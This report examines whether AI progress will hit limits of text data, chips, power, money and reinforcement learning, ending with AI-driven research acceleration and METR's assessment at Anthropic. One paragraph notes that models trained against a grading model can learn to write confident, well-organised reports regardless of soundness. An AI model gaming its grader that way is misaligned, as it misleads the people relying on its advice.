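These are mainly savings in compute. A rephrased article adds few new facts, so reaching the same loss sooner does not prove that the final loss will be lower. Kim and colleagues offer better evidence that synthetic text can stretch a fixed supply. They trained a model on 200 million tokens, then trained a second model of the same size and design on those tokens mixed with the first model's output. The second model clearly outperformed the first.

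Synthetic data can add something new when a computer can check it. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. Companies apply the same principle when they build tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. The shortage of human text is harder to overcome in open-ended work such as legal advice, which a computer can't easily check.

### Private text, books and video

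Epoch AI estimates that social networks and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Training on all of this text would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and the text belongs to rival companies, so no single developer is likely to get all of it.

AI companies are buying used books in bulk. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article on a Chinese technology site, describes orders of 1,000 to a million volumes. If an average book has 100,000 words, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent of the estimated stock. Such purchases could improve the quality of training data or its coverage of rare subjects, but they add little to the quantity. Companies could also pay people to write, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70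 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Other kinds of data could also help. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion. Together these are about three times the raw text of the indexed web, but at recent growth rates they would still not prevent a shortage. Scientific databases are far larger, but nobody has shown that a model learns much about language or reasoning from genome sequences. Muennighoff and colleagues found, however, that adding Python code to scarce English text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

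### How little data people need

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens is trained on 50,000 times as many, and one trained on 200 trillion is trained on a million times as many.

One objection is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the parameters of a frontier model, which take up terabytes. Another objection is that people also learn from sight, sound and touch, which might raise the total they learn from to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are blind or deaf get much less of this information and are just as intelligent.

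The Chinchilla formula suggests that model size explains very little of the difference, even though larger models learn more from each token. In a model with the best balance of size and data, a little under half of the removable error comes from limited size. An infinitely large model would have none of that error, so its error from limited data could be 1.82 times as large without raising the total. The formula's exponent for data is 0.28, so the infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)) to match the original model's error.

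The formula describes one way of training, and Kim and colleagues have shown that another can do better. They trained on 200 million tokens, about as much language as Patel attributes to a whole childhood, and got results that would otherwise have taken roughly five times as much data. That is real progress, but it is small compared with a gap of at least a factor of 50,000.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect, because a frontier model learns dozens of languages and more law, medicine and programming than any person could, and much of its training data goes towards that breadth. People also choose what to learn next and get corrections for their own mistakes, while a model in pretraining learns from whatever text it is given. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this point and predicts that the shift towards reinforcement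 learning will narrow the difference.

Even so, humans develop general intelligence without trillions of words. A shortage of text is therefore a limit on present training methods, which could be improved a great deal. Researchers can't tell from the human example what the better method is or how long they will need to find it.

Companies can also profit from AI without closing the gap. Patel points out that a developer can afford to train a model very inefficiently on a common office task, because it spreads the cost over billions of uses. The inefficiency matters more in work that continually involves unfamiliar problems, because there are few examples to train on.

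According to Patel, AI companies hope that automated AI researchers will eventually solve the problem. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that scarce data would slow such research but not stop it from accelerating. For example, if a shortage makes each advance take 50 percent longer, three successive advances that would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months take 18, 12 and 7.5 months instead. Each still takes less time than the one before, but the third arrives about a year later.

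## How far compute, power and money can grow

Developers have been increasing the compute in their largest training runs about fourfold a year. This growth requires chips, electricity, money and text, any of which could run short. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated how far each would allow training to grow. More than two years have passed, so its forecast can be compared with what has happened so far.

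### The 2024 forecast

Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each possible limit would allow by 2030. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Chip numbers in the table are in H100 equivalents. The H100 was the Nvidia chip that most developers were using at the time.

| Possible limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
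| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay between chips | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Combining these, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run, and it is the size that fourfold annual growth would reach by then, so this growth could continue until 2030. Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips.

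Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips using about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, developers to double the efficiency again by calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Meta's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States were using about 20 gigawatts at the time.

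Building power plants costs little compared with buying chips. Epoch AI calculated that new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20 percent to a developer's hardware costs, rising to 40 percent by 2030. Time is a bigger problem than cost, because a new transmission line takes about ten years and new power plants in the United States had been waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid.

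Communication delay limits training runs because a model adjusts its parameters after each batch of text, and the next batch can't start until every chip has the new values. Adding chips does not shorten the wait. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a fibre-optic loop 11,000 kilometres long connects data centres across the United States, and exchanging the results of one batch takes at least 0.11 seconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, that allows a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, or 300 times what Epoch AI expected by 2030. Delays inside a data centre are much shorter but far more frequent, and they produce the range in the table.

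### Where things stand in late 2026

Training runs have grown about as fast as Epoch AI expected. The largest runs of 2024 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and two years of growth at fourfold a year would bring that to 8 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run whose size is known, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The New York Times estimate for GPT-6 Astra, mentioned earlier, is close to 10^27. If growth continues at that rate, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is a little under four years away.

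The sites have grown too. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts of power and contained $7 billion of hardware (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). By November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

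Since mid-2024, the record for power at one site has grown 2.3-fold a year and the record for computing capacity 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in chips' energy efficiency at roughly 40 percent a year, which accounts for the difference.

Current construction plans suggest slower growth. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which would mean a doubling time of about 16 months. At that pace, no single site would reach 6 gigawatts until around the start of 2030. Companies can build a data centre in under two years, so a larger one may still appear, or a developer could link several sites.

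The supply of chips is growing quickly enough to support a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Such a run needs almost 20 million H100 equivalents, so if one company can obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

In 2024 Epoch AI expected the combined computing power of newly made AI chips to grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year, because factories would produce 30 to 100 percent more chips each year and each new chip would be faster. In October 2026 it reported that the actual rate since 2024 had been about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. If the total stock of AI computing power grows at that rate, it will pass the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips in late 2027.

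But 2.5-fold growth is much slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Counting operations also understates how much more work the chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The extra agent capacity helps companies serve more customers, but it does not necessarily speed up training.

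OpenAI has increased its compute about fourfold a year, faster than the world total has grown, by taking a larger share of that total. This can't continue for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would be using about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the total.

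### The cost of a training run

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says today's frontier systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million and calculated that if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites cost growth of 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and projections that a model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027.

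Such estimates usually spread the price of the chips over their working life and count only the part for the time a training run uses them, but somebody still has to buy the whole data centre. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the 6 gigawatts in Epoch AI's forecast would cost $300 billion.

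Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027 and the cost triples every year. World output is roughly $120 trillion.

| Start of year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in billions of dollars | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 2,187 |
| Percent of world output | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

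The cost reaches 1 percent of world output, or $1.2 trillion, after about six and a half years, in mid-2033. Growth of 5 percent a year in the world economy would delay this by only about four months. If the cost grew at the slower rate of 2.4-fold a year, it would reach 1 percent in early 2035.

Money would run short sooner, because the final training run is a tiny part of what the industry spends. Companies are already investing close to $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres, which is almost 1 percent of world output and about a thousand times the cost of the run in this example. If that ratio stayed the same, the $27 billion run of 2030 would come with annual investment of $27 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. So either single runs will take a much larger share of spending, or their cost will stop tripling well before 2033.

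Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require the industry to more than double its investment every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. That possibility is also the best argument for spending so much. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, and AI that could do a modest part of their work would justify investing trillions.

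### Borrowing against future revenue

Until AI earns that much, developers depend on lenders and investors. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies raised for the project.

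A company set up only for this deal is borrowing $34.5 billion, mostly to buy chips that it will lease to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments will repay the lenders. Broadcom, a chip company that profits from the sale, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the lenders with this protection accept 5.75 percent interest. Lenders without it, who are also repaid last, charge 8.5 percent. Because lenders were willing to commit so much to a company with so little revenue, Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

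Anthropic's obligations have since become much larger. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, which is about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. But revenue had grown 47 percent since the previous quarter, and after another year of growth at that quarterly rate, the same commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. Anthropic can probably afford them if it keeps growing quickly, but almost certainly can't if it stops growing.

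The large cloud companies are also stretching their finances. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds this year. The Bank warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble could spread more easily.

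The Broadcom deal is an example of the circularity. Guarantees like this make borrowing cheaper in good years, but they concentrate losses in a downturn. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom could lose chip sales and have to cover Anthropic's debt at the same time.

Some people in the industry think money is already the tightest limit. An article in The Information about a panel of executives from three cloud companies describes capital as the primary bottleneck, though such companies need to raise a lot of capital themselves. Bengio and colleagues think there will probably be enough power and chips for current growth to continue until 2030, but they consider it unknown whether investors will keep paying for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

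### Whether a larger budget buys a lasting lead

Investors will keep paying for larger training runs only if the resulting models earn more than cheaper ones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the lead a large budget buys will keep shrinking.

They compare two developers who both start with $1,000. One spends the same amount every year, while the other spends about 3.6 times as much each year as the year before. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that compute go 2.8 times as far. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the large developer's 14-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then use a scaling law of the Chinchilla type to turn effective compute into loss. Their formula gives these results:

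| Years after the start | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's budget | $1,000 | $46,000 | $580,000 | $340 million | $110 trillion |
| Small developer's loss above the floor | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large developer's loss above the floor | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Lead | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The lead peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks, because both developers are approaching the same minimum loss. By year 20, the large developer would have to spend nearly all of world output for a lead of 0.01. Under the 2020 scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the lead peaks after about ten years.

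The large developer's lead grows, however, when it is measured in time. In the same model, the small developer needs almost six years to reach the loss that the large one reached in three, and about 19 years to reach what the large one reached in ten. Each year of delay makes less and less difference to the loss.

Whether it also makes less difference to customers depends on what they want from a model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, proves that the lead always disappears in the long run on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, the lead can last or even grow. It disappears only if the measure rises extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

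The gap between two models can shrink when measured by accuracy but grow when measured by the length of job they can finish. Suppose a cheap model makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps and an expensive one in 0.1 percent. The expensive model is right 0.9 percentage points more often, and it has an even chance of finishing a job of 693 steps without a mistake, compared with 69 steps for the cheap one. Suppose that some years later the error rates have fallen to 0.1 percent for the cheap model and 0.001 percent for the expensive one. The difference in accuracy has shrunk to about 0.1 points, but the expensive model now has an even chance of finishing about 69,000 steps without a mistake, compared with 693 for the cheap one.

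Programmers who check a model's work every few hours will eventually find a cheap model good enough, while those who want to hand over months of work at a time will keep paying for the best. Similarly, a chess program on a budget smartphone can beat the world champion, so a stronger program is useless for beating people but still matters for beating other programs.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked for convergence in practice. On MMLU-Pro, the best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens has been catching up with the best model at any price. But the test has a maximum score, so the gap would eventually shrink even if the models did not become more similar in usefulness. Their comparison of models by size was inconclusive. They are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach models things that human text does not contain.

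If most customers want work that can only be done so well, cheap models will take over the market, and developers will struggle to pay for ever larger training runs. The public would still benefit, since cheap models spread capabilities widely. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that by 2026 a developer could reproduce a 2023 model for less than $10 million, even if the original training run had cost several times as much. If the most valuable work has no such limit, the best models will keep earning more, and their owners will have the money and the motive to train larger ones.

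### Slower growth and physical limits

Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Companies could keep buying chips with the same annual budget, and AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Ord cites, effective compute would grow about 3.9-fold a year instead of 12-fold, so a millionfold increase would take about ten years instead of five and a half. It might take longer, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

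A forum essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts a change of roughly this size. Training compute would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so scaling that takes about six years at the recent pace would take 20 to 25. Fourfold annual growth for six years multiplies compute by about 4,000. Spread over 22 years, that increase is about 46 percent a year, only slightly faster than chips improve on their own.

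Some slowdown is unavoidable, because growth at today's rates would soon take up a large part of the economy. If the power needed by the largest data centre kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 477 gigawatts by 2034, as much as the whole United States generated on average in 2023.

The laws of physics set a much more distant limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An H100 uses 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes 7 × 10^-13 joules, about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. An ordinary circuit erases many bits in each operation. If it erases a thousand, energy efficiency could still improve about 240,000-fold, which would take 37 years at 40 percent a year.

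Conventional silicon chips will probably stop improving earlier. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that such chips could become only about 200 times more energy-efficient than they were in 2023. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, they would reach that limit around 2039. Going further would take a different technology, such as reversible circuits, which save energy by not erasing information.

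## Whether reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and AI-run research escape the limits

Shortages of text, chips and money mainly limit pretraining, and developers have other ways to improve a model. Recent progress has depended less on enormous training runs than outsiders assumed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That ceiling is about a tenth of the New York Times estimate for GPT-6 Astra, yet some of these Claude models were among the best in the world.

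### Higher scores at the same loss

Kaplan uses OpenAI's own figures to show how much capability can rise while pretraining loss barely changes. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss as one another, but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of capability, but that a model with a higher loss may still be more capable.

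Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for most of the difference. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program finds that 4 reach the right answer. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus the average, which is 0.75 for a correct attempt and -0.25 for a wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and the tokens in wrong attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers become more common, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

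The method needs some successes to start from. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved models' results when they had one try at each problem, but that the original pretrained models solved more problems when given hundreds of tries. This suggests that the reinforcement learning they studied mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

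Reliability is still very valuable. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, but somebody then has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. A model that solves the problem 90 percent of the time is useful without this search, even if it has learned no new mathematics.

Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

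Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the visual puzzles that GPT-4o failed, have risen even more. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025 that o3 solved 3 percent of them. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, showing that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. Reinforcement learning can't explain the whole gain, because GPT-6.2 is also built on a much better pretrained model. The test also has a maximum score, so even steady improvement would look like a sudden leap in the middle of the range.

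Developers can sometimes raise a model's score without more training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games. The official test setup discarded the model's earlier reasoning during play. OpenAI kept that reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses older material so that a long session can continue. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official setup. Mowshowitz's later figures for GPT-6.2 Astra also depend on the setup, with 70.3 percent on the standard one and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Part of an apparent limit on a model's ability can therefore come from how people run it.

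### The price of further reinforcement learning

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for inference. On both charts, the points rose in roughly a straight line against a logarithmic compute axis, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. This is the logarithmic growth described at the start.

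In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared the slopes of the two lines. He estimated that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's score from about 20 to 80 percent, and that covering the same range through reinforcement learning would take about a ten-thousandfold increase. Other researchers had estimated that a thousandfold increase in inference compute helped about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, matching that step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

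In a companion essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord offers a reason why reinforcement learning takes so much compute. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the result was right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that this reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. This estimate doesn't measure how much capability the model gains, because one bit about whether a long proof works can be far more useful than thousands of bits about the wording of web pages.

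Ord's millionfold figure is also uncertain because it comes from one company's charts of one early model on one test, but later data point the same way. OpenAI (2025) announced that it had increased both reinforcement learning and inference compute another tenfold to develop o3, and that performance still clearly improved. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 147.1, up from o1's 142.7 four months earlier. That gain of 4.4 points is close to the pace of 14 points a year. Keeping up that pace with tenfold increases alone would take a thousandfold increase in compute every year.

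OpenAI could make the early increases because it started with so little reinforcement learning compute. Suppose pretraining a model uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total by only 9 percent. The next tenfold increase, to 100 units, almost doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. From then on, scaling up reinforcement learning depends on new data centres as much as scaling up pretraining does.

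The index had not slowed sharply by 2026, although it should have if increases in compute had been the only source of progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. This is 19 points above o3, about the gain that a steady 14 points a year would have produced by autumn 2026. Some of the gain came from better pretraining, and the rest presumably came from better reinforcement learning methods, since no company could have increased its compute a thousandfold in a year.

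### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues (2025) studied those methods in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a project that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. Instead of a power law, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

The parts are:

- S, the model's score before reinforcement learning, and A, the ceiling that the score approaches;
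- C, the compute spent on reinforcement learning;
- M, the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain;
- B, which sets how steeply the curve rises.

If B is 1, a run achieves half the possible gain with M units of compute, 91 percent with ten times as much, and 99 percent with a hundred times as much. The team fitted the curve to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the curve predicted the later part well.

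The ceiling depended on how the model was trained, so this is weaker evidence for a limit than it looks. Storing the numbers in the model's last layer with greater precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model reason for longer slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling than one with 8 billion parameters, and it passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Many other choices changed only how fast the score rose.

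So a developer who keeps adding compute to one model with one recipe will eventually waste it, but can start on a higher curve by improving the recipe or pretraining a better model. The scores measure the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 1, so like the test scores discussed earlier, they would flatten even if the model could go on to solve harder problems. Khatri and colleagues do establish that reinforcement learning does not remove the need for progress elsewhere, including in pretraining.

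Longer reasoning has a different drawback, the cost of each answer. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference every time somebody asks a question. A model that thinks a hundred times longer costs about a hundred times as much per answer, so the method suits a few valuable problems better than everyday use.

Falling prices quickly ease the limit on how long anyone can afford to let a model think. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI task by about three quarters every year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They point out that this would make today's most expensive results widely affordable even if the best models stopped improving. The limit therefore mostly affects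 how soon the public gets a given capability.

### Work that a computer can't grade

Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. This gap would matter less if learning to solve equations also made a model better at advising a business.

Reinforcement learning might help models with tasks they weren't trained on, because some of the habits it strengthens are general. Checking an assumption or starting again after a mistake helps with a contract as well as with a theorem. Early reasoning models provide some evidence for this. OpenAI had outside experts compare o3 with o1 on difficult real-world tasks and reported that o3 made 20 percent fewer major errors and was especially strong in programming, consulting and coming up with ideas.

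Cutting major errors by a fifth is useful, but modest for ten times the compute. The figure comes from the company that was selling the model, and it combines programming, which a computer can check, with consulting, which it can't, so it doesn't show how much the skills carry over from one to the other.

Developers can also widen the range of work they grade by asking experts to list what a good answer should contain and having another model score each attempt against the list. Training then rewards whatever the grading model scores highly, so if it gives high scores to confident, well-organised reports, the model being trained will learn to write them whether or not the advice is sound. Faulty code can also pass automated tests, but people can usually discover the fault sooner than they can discover that a company followed a bad strategy.

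AI doesn't necessarily improve equally in all subjects that are easy to grade, either. Computers can check work in both mathematics and software engineering, but on single-subject versions of Epoch AI's index, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Companies choose what to train on, and they are likely to choose differently.

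Only part of AI research can be checked automatically. A computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but choosing which of a thousand ideas to test in an expensive experiment takes judgement. If models can learn that judgement, they could help overcome their own limits.

### The feedback loop

Better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists and AI forecasters summarise this with a number, r.

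Software efficiency here means how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Cumulative research input is all the research anyone has done so far to improve it. The number r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Doubling cumulative research input makes efficiency four times as high if r is 2, but only about 1.41 times as high if r is 0.5.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. To double efficiency, AI researchers must multiply cumulative research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But after each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research a month, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

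| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

When r is exactly 1, the growing number of AI researchers offsets the growing difficulty of research, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r were 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months, which is impossible in practice. Genewein and colleagues expect that in any finite system, this kind of growth would meet some obstacle and bend into an S-shape, but nobody knows at what point it would slow.

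If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, but progress doesn't reach a ceiling. With r at 0.5, efficiency grows by the same amount every month, so it eventually passes any level, though each doubling takes longer than the last. A weak feedback loop therefore means that AI's capabilities won't have runaway growth on their own, but it doesn't prove that they are bounded.

The table leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour makes research only 1.41 times as fast, and r would have to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. That threshold is lower if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, or if AI systems choose experiments better than people do.

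Jaffe and Sherburn tested the second possibility in *TasteVal* (October 2026). They had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and interpret the results for eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so better programming could not explain a better score. They also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task, and the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

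If that result held for a whole company, its existing chips would support more than twice as much useful experimentation. But the test covered only eight tasks, and tasks that suit such a test are small enough to repeat many times. Researchers at leading companies also have to judge whether an idea that works on a small model will work on a model thousands of times larger, and a wrong judgment can waste months.

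### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed measurement of the loop in practice. A small team worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because earlier figures had understated Anthropic's progress or because its models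 are less tuned to the tests. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current effect.

On that guess, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of about twice. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the gain in messier work could be smaller.

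Even so, the result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the loop described above.) Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much harder to see in released models alone, so the unreleased models are important to the conclusion, and outsiders can't test those either.

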